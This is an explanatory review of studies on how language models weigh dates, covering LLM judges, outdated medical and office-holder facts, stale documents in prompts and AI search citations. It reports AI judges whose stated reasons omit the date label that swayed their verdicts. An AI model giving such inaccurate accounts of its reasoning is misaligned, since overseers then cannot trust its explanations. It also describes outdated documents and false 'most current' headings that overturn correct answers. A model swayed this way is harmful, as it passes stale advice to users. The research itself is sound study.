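GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of the 100 factual pairs when that answer carried the 2025 label, and in 42 when it carried the 1950 label. This 30-percentage-point difference is the *verdict shift*. The texts and their positions were the same in both runs, so neither answer quality nor an order effect can explain it. Across the two runs, the answer labelled 2025 won 65% of the time. A judge that ignored the labels would choose the same text in both runs, so each label would win exactly half the time.

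GPT-4o chose the first story 77% of the time when that story was labelled 2025 and 61% when it was labelled 1950. The model favoured the first story under either label, but subtracting one figure from the other cancels out that order effect and leaves a verdict shift of 16 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a shift of 16 points on the factual answers and 4 on the stories.

The paper gives no margins of error, but its percentages allow a rough check. In the least favourable case, GPT-4o's 30-point shift consists of 58 pairs that switched towards the 2025 label and 28 that switched away from it. If either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about twice in 1,000 tries. Gemini's 4-point shift on the stories could much more easily be due to chance. Even if only four pairs switched, all towards the 2025 label, four switches would all go in the same direction by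 chance one time in eight.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* extended the test to six judges, with Gemini 2.0 Flash in place of the later Gemini. On the factual answers, the shift was 13 points for Gemini, 30 for GPT-4o, 32 for Qwen3, and 37 for both Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On the stories, it was 9 points for Gemini, 14 for Llama 3, 16 for GPT-4o, 29 for Qwen3 and 31 for Gemma 3. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, had the largest shift on the stories, at 71 points, and picked the story labelled 2025 in about 86% of comparisons.

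In the same paper, the researchers also labelled the texts as the work of a male or a female writer. Swapping those labels moved verdicts by between −6 and +4 points, with no consistent direction, so swapping labels does not by itself produce shifts of 30 points. Only the smallest date effects, such as the 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash on stories, are close in size to the gender effects.

Both papers define the verdict shift in two ways that can give different values. The description of the method defines it as the proportion of verdicts that change when the labels swap, while the results use the difference in how often the judge picks the first text. If 35 pairs out of 100 switch towards the 2025 label and 5 switch away from it, the proportion is 40% but the difference is 30 points. The difference is the better measure of a recency preference because random switches in opposite directions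 cancel out. The proportion counts every change regardless of direction, which is also a weakness of the switching rate that Fang and colleagues reported.

A gap of 75 years is also extreme, and the words "a long time ago" emphasise it. For some factual questions, a judge could have good reason to distrust an answer from 1950. An explanation of earthquakes from that year, for example, would predate geologists' acceptance that continents move. But the judge can read the whole answer, which should make the date much less informative. Stories contain no findings that later research could overturn, so there is even less reason to mark them down for their age.

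The 1950 label was also hard to believe on many of the factual answers. They came from Reddit, which did not exist until 2005, and some probably read like posts on a modern forum. A judge might mark an answer down because the label was plainly false, rather than because the answer seemed old. Neither paper tested a smaller gap, such as 2015 against 2025, which is closer to the choices researchers usually face. Fang and colleagues suggest that the size of the gap may affect how strong the preference is, but they didn't vary it in their experiment with pairs either.

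It is also unclear whether the judges rewarded the 2025 label or penalised the 1950 one. A comparison without labels would help. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used a similar comparison in *Whose Facts Win?* to study how the named source of a claim affects a model's answer. They gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of conflicting statements about invented people, places and things, so the models couldn't rely on memorised knowledge. They measured the probability of each answer without a source, then how much naming the sources changed it. They also presented every pair in both orders and tested the results for statistical significance. Nobody has published a test of date labels with all of these controls.

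A text without a date may not be a neutral baseline. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that model judges scored identical texts differently depending on whether the filename suggested a human or an AI author, and that an uninformative filename often led to lower scores than either. A missing date could lower scores in the same way, so an experimenter would also need a comparison in which both texts carry the same date. The study also found that a label's effect often depended heavily on the particular text, which is a reason to use more than 100 pairs.

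### The date rarely appears in the judges' reasons

In both papers, the judges had to give a brief reason for each verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, neither model mentioned the date in any of its reasons. They wrote about qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

The later paper found more variation. On the factual answers, Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons and Gemma 3 in 46%, while the other four judges never did. On the stories, Qwen3 mentioned it in 5% and Gemini in 1%, and the rest, including Gemma 3, never did. Claude 3 Haiku showed a 71-point shift without ever mentioning the date, so its reasons alone gave no sign that the label had made any difference.

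Mentioning the date was not associated with a smaller preference. On the factual answers, verdicts shifted by 32 points for Qwen3 and 37 for Gemma 3, about the same as the 30 for GPT-4o and 37 for Llama 3. Mentioning a label also does not show that it influenced the verdict. When the researchers labelled the writers by ethnicity, Qwen3 mentioned the label in 46% of its reasons on the factual answers and Gemma 3 in 25%. But swapping those labels shifted Qwen3's verdicts by only 3 points and Gemma 3's not at all.

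The papers describe these reasons as part of the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. But the prompt asked for a short explanation after the chosen answer, so the model wrote its reason when it had already given its verdict. The experiments show that such explanations are a poor way to detect a recency preference, but not whether a model that reasons at length before its verdict would mention the date more often or rely on it less.

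### Possible causes

Models may learn from their training text to prefer newer date labels, because "outdated" is usually a criticism there and "state of the art" is usually praise. Fang and colleagues consider this possible, but they did not test it and could not rule out other explanations. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training text contains these associations, then compare how they respond to date labels. None of the studies of date labels described here did this.

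A judge can prefer both newer texts and older authors. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, the judges tended to favour texts labelled as the work of an old author over those labelled as the work of a young one. Schuster and colleagues also found that most of their models slightly preferred older people as sources. This suggests that models associate a text's age and its author's age with different things, rather than having a general preference for anything new or young.

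The preference could also come from human ratings. Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and if people favour answers that cite newer work, the model may learn to do the same. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a dataset in which 102 researchers chose between AI-written answers to scientific questions. The answers cited papers by author and year. The analysis accounted for each answer's length and content, and the number and variety of its citations.

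The human raters showed no clear preference for newer citations. An answer's chance of winning rose by 0.7 percentage points when its citations were older by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in the data), with a margin of error from −0.3 to 1.7. Four model judges slightly favoured newer citations on the same comparisons, by 0.4 to 0.6 points, but none of these results was statistically significant either.

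This suggests, but doesn't prove, that human ratings aren't the cause. About 80% of the citations were from after 2019, so the data provide little evidence about how people respond to much older work. Developers may also have trained their models on ratings that follow a different pattern.

Hou and colleagues and *The Judge Who Never Admits* both tested the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Its verdicts shifted by 37 points when the prompt labelled two factual answers as 75 years apart, but by only about 0.4 points for a typical difference in the age of the citations. The studies also used different prompts and questions, but the contrast suggests that a strong response to an explicit date label need not carry over to the ordinary dates in a reference list.

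Hou and colleagues also changed the publication years in the reference lists of answers from a smaller dataset of 169 pairs, leaving the text of the answers alone. They used either random wrong years from the past or years in the future. Both changes made all four model judges less likely to choose the altered answer. The wrong past years lowered that likelihood by 2.7 to 9.2 points more than the future years did, depending on the judge, even though a future publication date is impossible.

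That result would make sense if the judges penalised old references, but the experiment can't confirm that they did. Scrambling the words in the references' titles also made the judges less likely to choose an answer, so they may respond to any visible error. To test whether age matters, the experiment would need to compare wrong years that made the references older with wrong years that made them newer but still possible.

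Training a model to predict which research will succeed may teach it to prefer newer ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes models trained to pick the better of two research ideas. The researchers checked for this preference by comparing accuracy on pairs where the later idea was better with accuracy on pairs where the earlier one was. On the easiest pairs, all but one of the trained models showed a strong bias towards the newer idea. If the later idea was more often the better one in the training data, a model could earn rewards by learning to recognise newer topics and methods, even without seeing a date. The check doesn't show whether this happened, or whether the models had the bias before training.

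The experiments may also imply that the date matters. When someone asks which of two answers is better and gives the year of each, the year seems relevant, and a model that has learned to follow such hints might use it for that reason alone. Researchers could test this by placing the same dates among other routine details, such as a file number and a page count, and checking whether the dates then change the model's verdict less.

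### Tests on the models of 2026

Fang and colleagues and the two papers on judges tested only models released in 2025 or earlier. No published study has repeated either experiment on the leading models of 2026. Fitch's test of Gemma 4 is related but did not isolate the effect of the date.

The closest evidence comes from *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026), which gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page and asked about a fact that had changed between them. For example, the page on the ice hockey player Jordan Harris listed his team as the Columbus Blue Jackets in August 2024 and the Boston Bruins in July 2025. The question was which team he played for on 16 July 2025, so the newer version had the right answer.

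Both versions showed the true date of the revision. They also carried an invented *collection date*, the day someone had supposedly downloaded the page. This date should have made no difference, because downloading a page doesn't change how old it is. In one run, the older version had a collection date of 16 July, the same day as the question, and the newer version had 17 July. In the other run, the researchers swapped the collection dates.

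Across 595 pages, five open models gave the right answer 38 to 51 percentage points less often when the older version had the date that matched the question. The drop was almost as large on a separate set of pages when the researchers told the models not to choose by collection date.

The models respond strongly to an irrelevant date, but not because they prefer the newer one. In the Harris example, they moved towards the version with the earlier collection date because it matched the day in the question. The researchers also replaced the day after the question with the day before it, which made the matching date the later of the two. If the models preferred newer dates, the drop should have grown, but it shrank to between 29 and 40 points. In three of the models, it was clearly smaller than in a repeat of the original test on the same pages. When both collection dates fell months after the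 question, swapping them had little effect.

Two leading commercial models of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, did much better. On 128 of the Wikipedia pages, the swap lowered their accuracy by at most 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. On 128 invented records, where the models could not rely on memory, both answered every question correctly in their high-effort setting, whichever version had the matching date. In the low-effort setting, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14 points, mostly because it gave longer answers that still included the right one.

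Reasoning before answering may account for part of this improvement. When the researchers let Qwen3.5, one of the five open models, reason first, its drop shrank from 30 points to 11. They couldn't run the same comparison on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, because users can't turn off reasoning in either model.

These two models resisted an irrelevant collection date, but they might still favour an answer labelled 2025 over one labelled 1950. Repeating the test with those labels would take only 400 prompts per model, two for each of the 200 pairs.

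## When the facts have changed, do models give the older or the newer answer?

The experiments on date labels changed only a text's date, but often the content changes too. When a company appoints a new chief executive or a medical review reaches a different conclusion, there is an older answer and a newer one. Which one a model gives depends largely on whether it answers from memorised knowledge or from documents in its prompt.

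### Why memorised facts can lean old

Suppose a chief executive led a company for ten years and left one year before a model's training cutoff. Ten years of news stories and annual reports name that person, and many are still online and written in the present tense, while only one year of text names the successor. There is also less text about that last year than there eventually will be, because people keep writing about a year long after it ends. A model that learns from repetition could easily give the predecessor's name when asked who runs the company.

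In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) looked up the titles of medical reviews published since 2000 in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data anyone can search. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily from the earliest reviews to the latest. A separate test would be needed to show that more frequent mentions of older work make a model give older answers.

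### Office-holders who have been replaced

A model that names a former chief executive may never have learned the successor's name, or it may have learned both names and still give the old one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tried to tell these cases apart. They used Wikidata, a public database, to collect 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. All four are *base models*, which can continue a text but have not been trained as chatbots.

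The researchers first asked a plain question, "Who is the [role] of [organisation or country]?", and compared the probabilities each model gave the older and newer names. Each model gave the older name the higher probability in 53% to 54% of cases.

They then asked again with a date on which the newer person held the post: "As of [date], who was…?" If the newer name's probability still averaged less than about 5% per word or part of a word, they treated the name as unknown to the model and dropped the case. This left 28% of the cases for the smallest model and 66% for Llama.

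In some of the retained cases, the older name led when the question had no date, but the newer name led once a date was added. These made up 4.1% of retained cases for the smaller Qwen, 7.1% for the larger Qwen, 8.5% for Mistral and 10.3% for Llama. In every model, the rate was highest for heads of state, ranging from 7% to 24% across the models.

That count is narrow, and models preferred the older name more often than that. Llama put the older name ahead in at least 53% of all cases, and the filter removed only 34%. Even if the older name led in every removed case, it must also have led in at least 29% of the retained cases (19% of all cases). Only 10.3% of the retained cases met the full definition. In the other retained cases where the older name led, adding the date did not put the newer name clearly ahead.

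The researchers tried two other prompts on the cases that did meet the definition. Putting a short date such as "In 2023:" before the plain question corrected 61% to 81% of them, though a high rate is less impressive here because the researchers had selected these cases for giving the newer name when the question was dated. Asking for the "current, most up-to-date fact" without giving a year corrected only 15% to 42%. A user who asks for the latest information may therefore still get the old answer.

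Models probably don't give older answers only because they work from an outdated date. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that base models usually place "now" close to their training cutoff, but a model can do that and still favour an office-holder from an earlier year.

### What happens inside the model

Hossain and colleagues also changed the models' internal calculations. These models process a question in 28 or 32 layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, to the next. The researchers ran each question with and without a date. They then copied the activations for the last piece of the question from the dated run into the undated one, one layer at a time.

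Doing this at the most effective layer switched the preferred name from the older to the newer in 72% to 85% of cases. That layer was always late in the series, and in Llama it was the last. By that point, the activations may already contain the answer from the dated run, so the experiment is better evidence of where the choice is complete than of how the model makes it.

In a second experiment, the researchers calculated the average change that a date makes to the activations and added it to the undated run. The newer name then overtook the older one in 29% to 62% of cases, compared with 18% to 31% after a random change of the same size. The difference was large for the bigger Qwen (62% against 18%) but small for Mistral (29% against 24%). This is good evidence, at least for Qwen, that the model stores the newer fact and that a specific internal change can bring it out.

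These models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the main results compare the probabilities of two names that the researchers supplied. When the models wrote freely, they often gave a definition or other text instead of a name. The researchers did not count how often each name appeared in the training text, and they tested the repetition explanation only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families, which also differ in their data and cutoffs.

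### What FreshBench calls nostalgia

*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced FreshBench, which tests models on forecasting questions with several possible answers. One question asked which range President Biden's approval rating would fall into on 7 June 2024. For each of 30 models, the researchers compared accuracy on questions that closed in the 20 months before the model's release with accuracy on questions that closed 20 to 40, 40 to 60 and 60 to 80 months before it.

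The researchers say a model has a *nostalgia bias* if it is significantly more accurate on the older questions, and a *neophilia bias* if it is more accurate on the recent ones. Nostalgia was the most common result and neophilia the least common. The models' advantage on older questions was generally larger for questions from further back.

FreshBench never has a model choose between an older and a newer answer to the same question, so it doesn't directly test the preference these names suggest. A model trained on less text about recent events would also count as nostalgic. This is likely here because developers release a model some months after its training cutoff, so some of the "recent" questions may have closed after its training data ended. The questions also differ from one period to another, and the older ones may have been easier. FreshBench is therefore better evidence of limited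 knowledge of recent events than of a preference for old facts.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the models on questions from after their release, whose outcomes the models could not have learned. GPT-4o correctly answered 62% of questions from before its release, but 39% of those from July and August 2024.

### Medical verdicts that changed

Vladika and colleagues built their main test, MedRevQA, from systematic reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in them. Each of its 16,501 questions has one of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to decide. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the research questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. These 512 form a second test, MedChangeQA.

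One of its questions is whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers said larger trials were needed to answer it. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, although the benefit may be small.

The researchers asked eight models the questions without giving them any documents. On the full set, the average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. On the questions whose verdicts had changed, the models gave the outdated verdict between 32% (OLMo 2) and 41% (DeepSeek V3) of the time.

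The researchers take this as evidence that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge. But a model that guessed at random among three verdicts would also pick the outdated one a third of the time. The models scored only between 26 and 35 out of 100 against the latest verdicts, so many of their answers may have been little better than guesses.

Six of the eight models matched the outdated verdicts better than the latest ones, by between 0.2 and 4.8 points. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the latest verdicts better, by 7.4 and 2.9 points. Differences in how cautious the models are could explain part of this. A model that always answered "not enough information" would match 46% of the outdated verdicts (237 of 512) and 31% of the latest (160 of 512), even if it remembered none of the reviews. A model that always answered "supported" would match 30% of the outdated verdicts and 43% of the latest.

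OLMo 2's results don't fit the repetition explanation well. Its training text mentions older reviews more often, yet it did slightly better on the latest verdicts. Repetition may still matter, but it did not determine the answers in the one model where the researchers could measure it.

More recent models can often produce the newer answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested 12 models on medical recommendations that had been reversed. Accuracy was 88% to 100% on 33 reversals that happened years before the models' release. On 87 recent reversals, it ranged from 61% for a small Qwen2.5 to 90% for DeepSeek V3, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 87%. The two sets contain different questions, so the recent ones may also have been harder. In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of questions correctly, depending on the field.

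Models can also get the older version wrong. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested models on both current and superseded medical guidelines. Accuracy on the superseded recommendations was 25% to 54% of the accuracy on current ones, the opposite of what we would expect if models always recalled older facts better. One possible reason is that a new guideline replaces the old one on websites and in teaching materials, whereas old news stories about a chief executive stay online. Prior and colleagues found that models made both kinds of error in German law, applying repealed rules to new cases and new rules to old ones.

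### When the only document is out of date

A model given a document can rely on the text and ignore what it remembers. Ahmed and colleagues examined what happens when that text is outdated. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without help, and then added one genuine but outdated document. They mention a recommendation like the doctor's. Vitamin D with calcium was once standard for preventing fractures, but guidelines later withdrew or narrowed that advice.

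In medicine, an outdated document marked only with its year overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Some of the higher figures reflect compliance with that instruction, so the lower ones better measure the influence of the document itself. In a stress test of GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

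Part of the experiment tested a false claim of newness. The first heading read "Retrieved documentation from" a given year, and the second read "Most current retrieved documentation", with the same year in brackets. On the questions used for this comparison, the second heading raised the share of overturned answers from 36% to 60% for Qwen. For Llama, the share rose from 30% to 34%, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. The second heading also labelled the advice a "recommended approach", which may have added to its effect. Still, the Qwen result suggests that a claim to be current can make an old document more persuasive, even when its real year is visible.

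The researchers then tested whether models use dates to work out if a document still applies. For 50 reversals, they showed the same old document and asked the same question on two dates, one before the advice changed and one after. The right answer switched from old to new, but Qwen2.5 72B switched in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. If the prompt stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen made all 50 switches and Llama made 47 or 50, depending on the format.

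A publication date shows how old advice is, but not whether anyone has replaced it. Without a newer document or a stated end date, even a careful reader might not be able to tell. The low scores therefore don't show that the large models ignore dates. These models can compare dates almost perfectly when given the date the old advice expired.

### When the prompt contains both versions

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave models an outdated passage together with its replacement. They found facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia in 2024 and wrote questions about those facts. Each passage showed the date it was last modified, and the prompt included the current date and an instruction to prioritise the most current information.

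Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions correctly when given one current passage and two irrelevant ones. Adding an outdated passage lowered its accuracy to 81%. Accuracy fell from 89% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 77% to 54% for Qwen2.5 7B.

The order of the passages made a large difference, even with only the two versions in the prompt:

| Model | Correct with the newer passage first | Correct with the older passage first |
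|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 70% |

A model that followed the dates would score the same in both columns. Both Llama models did better when the newer passage came first, while Qwen did much better when it came last. Averaging the two orders largely removes this effect and gives 83% for the larger Llama, 68% for the smaller one and 56% for Qwen. The largest model chose the newer fact most of the time, but position still affected its answers despite the instruction to use current information.

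Recognising that a passage was out of date did not always help either. The researchers separately asked the models whether each passage was current. Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of the questions correctly when it judged both passages correctly, but only 52% when it judged only the outdated one correctly.

More recent models do better when the prompt makes clear which version is new. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to medical guidelines. Each model received the earlier recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then wrote its own recommendation. Another model, GPT-5, judged the answers.

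Depending on the model, 87% to 98% of answers reflected the change, but only 51% to 78% included everything that mattered about it. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 98% of its answers reflecting the change, 92% clinically correct and 78% complete.

Most of the incomplete answers had faults other than outdated advice. In Qwen3 4B, which the researchers studied most closely, 41% of answers were incomplete, but only 6% kept outdated content. Common faults included leaving out an important condition or misstating the strength of a recommendation. Telling the model to put the updated evidence first reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, but raised the share of complete answers only from 58.5% to 59.3%.

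The missing details could still matter to a patient. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the answers, a sample that included extra cases of certain kinds of change. They found 144 incomplete and judged 61 of those clinically wrong.

### Position, source and repetition

When two documents disagree, a model can respond to things other than their dates, such as their order in the prompt. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on six kinds of disagreement, including conflicts over time, and found a consistent bias towards evidence that came earlier in the prompt. But in ConflictBank, an earlier set of experiments described in *MillStone* (2025), larger models favoured later evidence. Llama and Qwen also gave opposite results in HoH, so we can't assume that all models lean the same way.

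ConflictBank also found that models prefer evidence that agrees with what they have memorised. This preference could favour either older or newer evidence. A model that has memorised the former chief executive's name may choose the older of two documents, while one that has memorised the latest guideline may correctly reject the older one. The HoH results probably partly reflect this preference, because Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, before the Wikipedia changes in the test. For many of those questions, what the model had memorised would have agreed with the outdated passage.

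The source's credibility also matters. In tests by Schuster and colleagues on invented facts, 11 of 13 models preferred statements from governments and newspapers to statements from private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. If repetition has the same effect when sources differ in date, ten web pages that repeat an old finding could outweigh one page that reports its correction. But the tests did not vary the sources' dates, so they can't show how models weigh date against repetition or credibility.

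### Superseded facts and open disputes

A company's new chief executive replaces the previous one, but a new trial adds to the evidence from older trials. The combined evidence may still favour the earlier result or leave the question open. In MedChangeQA, some verdicts moved from a firm answer to "not enough information" as research accumulated.

*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs models to put the most recent credible information first when documents disagree because some are outdated. When documents report conflicting opinions or research results, it instructs models to present the different positions and avoid taking sides unless the evidence clearly favours one. A model that applied the first rule to every disagreement would often present the latest study as if it had settled the matter.

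Medical researchers will often find papers that disagree. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) scored how strongly biomedical papers contradicted one another and grouped them by publication date. Most papers from before 2000 had low scores, while around half or more of those from 2010 to 2025 fell into the two highest score ranges. The paper attributes this to both the growth of medical research and the overturning of earlier consensus, so an older paper is not necessarily obsolete just because a recent one contradicts it.

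Models often fail to say that such disagreements exist. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 32B documents on 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They split each answer into claims and checked each claim against every document. Between 50% and 56% of the claims were supported by at least one document and contradicted by at least one other. Prompts that asked for more balance made little difference. However, on average only 14% to 19% of the documents relevant to a claim contradicted it, so many of these claims may have had majority support.

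In a more extreme test, Schuster and colleagues gave models two conflicting statements about an invented person or place, with nothing in the prompt to show which was true, and let them answer "Can't be answered". Qwen2.5 7B gave that answer an average probability of 2%, while the 32-billion-parameter version gave it 59%. Neither this test nor the one by Liu and colleagues varied the dates of the conflicting texts, so it is still unknown whether a newer date makes models more likely to treat an open scientific question as settled.

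## Do AI search tools favour recent pages?

In the experiments on conflicting documents, researchers chose what the model would read. When someone asks ChatGPT or Claude a question with web search switched on, software makes that choice, and it can favour newer pages before the model compares them. Most audits find that AI tools cite newer pages than Google returns. Showing that they miss better old pages is much harder, and the closest test comes from German law.

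### Only some searches call for fresh results

Search engines ranked recent pages higher long before language models existed. Someone who typed "circus" in the week Britney Spears released an album of that name probably wanted the album. A few years later, someone who typed the same word more likely wanted a show with acrobats.

*Towards Recency Ranking in Web Search* (Dong et al., 2010) describes a Yahoo system that handled queries calling for recent results separately. A classifier picked out these queries, and a ranking model trained on similar ones ordered the pages using several signs of how recent each page was. The classifier had high precision, meaning it was usually right when it flagged a query, so it sent few searches for older material to this model by mistake.

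A search engineer's blog post, also titled *Towards Recency Ranking in Web Search*, explains how the classifier worked. The classifier compared what people searched for and what websites published at two points in time. If a query had become more probable by the later point, the system treated it as a request for fresh results. After an earthquake, for example, searches for the nearest town and articles naming it would both increase sharply.

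Queries that need fresh pages are a minority of searches, but not a negligible one. Zhang, Konda and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Recurrent Event Queries for Web Search*, estimated that just one kind, queries about events that recur at regular intervals, made up as much as 6% of search traffic.

Yahoo also published a scale for combining relevance with freshness on time-sensitive queries, which Chinese-language reading notes on *Ranking Relevance in Yahoo Search* reproduce:

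| Relevance alone | Very fresh | Fresh | Slightly outdated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Perfect | Perfect | Excellent | Good |
| Excellent | Perfect | Excellent | Good | Fair |
| Good | Good | Good | Fair | Bad |
| Fair | Fair | Fair | Bad | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |

A new page moves up one grade only if it is already excellent. Most pages drop two grades if they are stale. Pages whose content does not depend on time keep their original grade.

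Suppose a page about the 1995 fracture trial perfectly matches the doctor's question. If Yahoo had counted the question as time-sensitive and the page as stale, the page would have dropped to "Good", below a newer page that was only an "Excellent" match. If Yahoo had counted the page as unaffected by time, it would have stayed at the top. Either decision is defensible for a medical trial, and the doctor would not see which one Yahoo had made.

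### The year in the search query

In AI search tools, the model first rewrites the user's question into its own search queries. These queries can be about the current year even when the question has nothing to do with it.

According to Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, when the company launched web search for Claude, it found that Claude was "needlessly appending 2025" to its queries, which biased the results and made Claude perform worse. Anthropic corrected this by rewording the search tool's description. The company doesn't say how often Claude had added the year. If a model searched for "supplement hip fracture prevention 2025", the 1995 trial might not appear in the results.

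Chen and Koudas measured how often two small models from 2026 added the current year to their search queries. Given 651 questions about US home internet, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano added it to 23% of its queries and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 2%. Broadband prices and speeds change often, so the year may have been useful in many of those searches, but the study doesn't separate the useful cases from the needless ones.

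When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT the same question twice on one day, its two sets of search queries overlapped by less than 3% on average, and its cited pages by 15%. A user could therefore find an old study on one attempt and miss it on the next.

Developers sometimes instruct models to include the year in search queries. Google's template of instructions for Gemini 3 Flash, as reproduced by the third-party site Tabbit, requires the model to use the current date and year when it writes search queries for time-sensitive questions. The template also includes the reminder "Remember it is 2026 this year."

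The same template gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, which helps explain the reminder. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that base models usually place "now" near their training cutoff. A model that does this might search for "best broadband 2024" in 2026 and get pages that are too old. The developer Puneet_Sai complained on Google's forum, in *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search*, of outdated results from an earlier Gemini model. One complaint doesn't show how common this fault is, but the fault is the opposite of the one Anthropic found in Claude.

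Anthropic also publishes guidance on when Claude should search. Claude is supposed to search for information that is current, changing or outside its training data, such as news, prices and statistics, but to answer questions about established facts or the fundamentals of science without searching. Neither Google's template nor Anthropic's guidance requires the newest source for every question.

If Anthropic's rule leads Claude to search mainly when a question needs current information, most of its citations will be recent even when it always picks the best page available. A high share of recent citations therefore doesn't by itself show that Claude favours recent pages.

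### What the search engine stores and what the model sees

A search engine looks for pages in its *index*, a stored copy of the web. Elsas and Dumais (2010), in *Leveraging Temporal Dynamics of Document Content in Relevance Ranking*, pointed out that search systems at the time kept only one version of each document in the index. If a government website replaces the text of a law, the old wording disappears from the index once the search engine revisits the page. Someone looking for the old law will then find the new one, even if the ranking doesn't favour recent pages.

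After the search engine ranks its results, the model may see a date beside each one. Anthropic's search tool returns a "page age" field with each page's title and address. In the documentation's example, a search for the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date returns his Wikipedia article with the date 30 April 2025. The article is more than 20 years old, so the date must refer to a later edit or copy, and it has no bearing on when Shannon was born. A model that favours newer date labels, as Fang and colleagues concluded that rerankers do, could still rate the page more highly because of that date.

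Most pages drop out before the model's own preferences matter much. In Chen and Koudas's test, ChatGPT on average consulted 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of its search results, but only 3.5% of those in 11th to 20th place.

Part of that difference comes from the order of the sources. Chen and Koudas also gave the models eight sources in eight different orders, without letting them search. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it in 57% to 59% of answers wherever it appeared. If a search engine puts newer pages at the top, ChatGPT may cite them more often even if it ignores their dates.

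### How old are the pages that AI tools cite?

Chen and colleagues at the University of Toronto ran the main academic comparison of AI tools with ordinary search. They gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Perplexity and Google the same 200 requests, 100 for rankings of consumer electronics and 100 about cars, and compared up to ten pages per request from each system. The AI tools' median pages were newer than Google's on both subjects, but the gap was much larger for cars. There, the median page was 148 days old for Claude, 162 for GPT-4o, 217 for Perplexity and 493 for Google.

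These medians cover only the pages that had a usable date. On cars, the researchers could date 61% of Claude's pages and 73% of GPT-4o's, but only 44% of Google's and 43% of Perplexity's. With more than half of their ages missing, the true medians for Google and Perplexity could be much higher or lower than the reported ones. If most of Google's undated pages were new, its typical page might be no older than Claude's. The electronics figures are more reliable, although more than a third of Google's pages there had no date.

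The tools also cited different kinds of website. In a separate set of 300 electronics questions, 34% of Google's results came from social media and forums, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude's, 65% of which were to independent media and review sites. Review sites often republish their lists of recommended products, so their pages can have newer dates than forum threads that have stayed online for years. A tool that favours professional reviews over forums could therefore cite newer pages even if it doesn't favour recent dates.

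The most widely quoted figures come from Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools. Law (2025), in *New Study*, analysed 17 million links that Ahrefs collected from AI assistants and Google. The pages that the assistants cited were 1,064 days old on average, compared with 1,416 for Google's ordinary results. (The article's headline comparison uses 1,432 days for Google, but its table gives that figure for Google's AI Overviews.) These averages are far higher than the Toronto medians partly because a few very old pages can raise an average a lot.

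The gap shrank from about 25% to 13% when Law used the date of each page's last update. By that measure, the average age was 909 days for pages cited by the assistants and 1,047 days for Google's. Some of these dates must be unreliable or come from different sets of pages, because the pages ChatGPT cited were on average first published 958 days ago but last updated 989 days ago, and a page can't be updated before it is published. The article also doesn't say whether the assistants and Google received the same questions.

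One of Law's comparisons suggests that search tools don't necessarily cite newer pages when a language model writes the answer. The pages cited in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, were on average 16 days older than those in the ordinary results. The comparison included only the first three citations in each summary.

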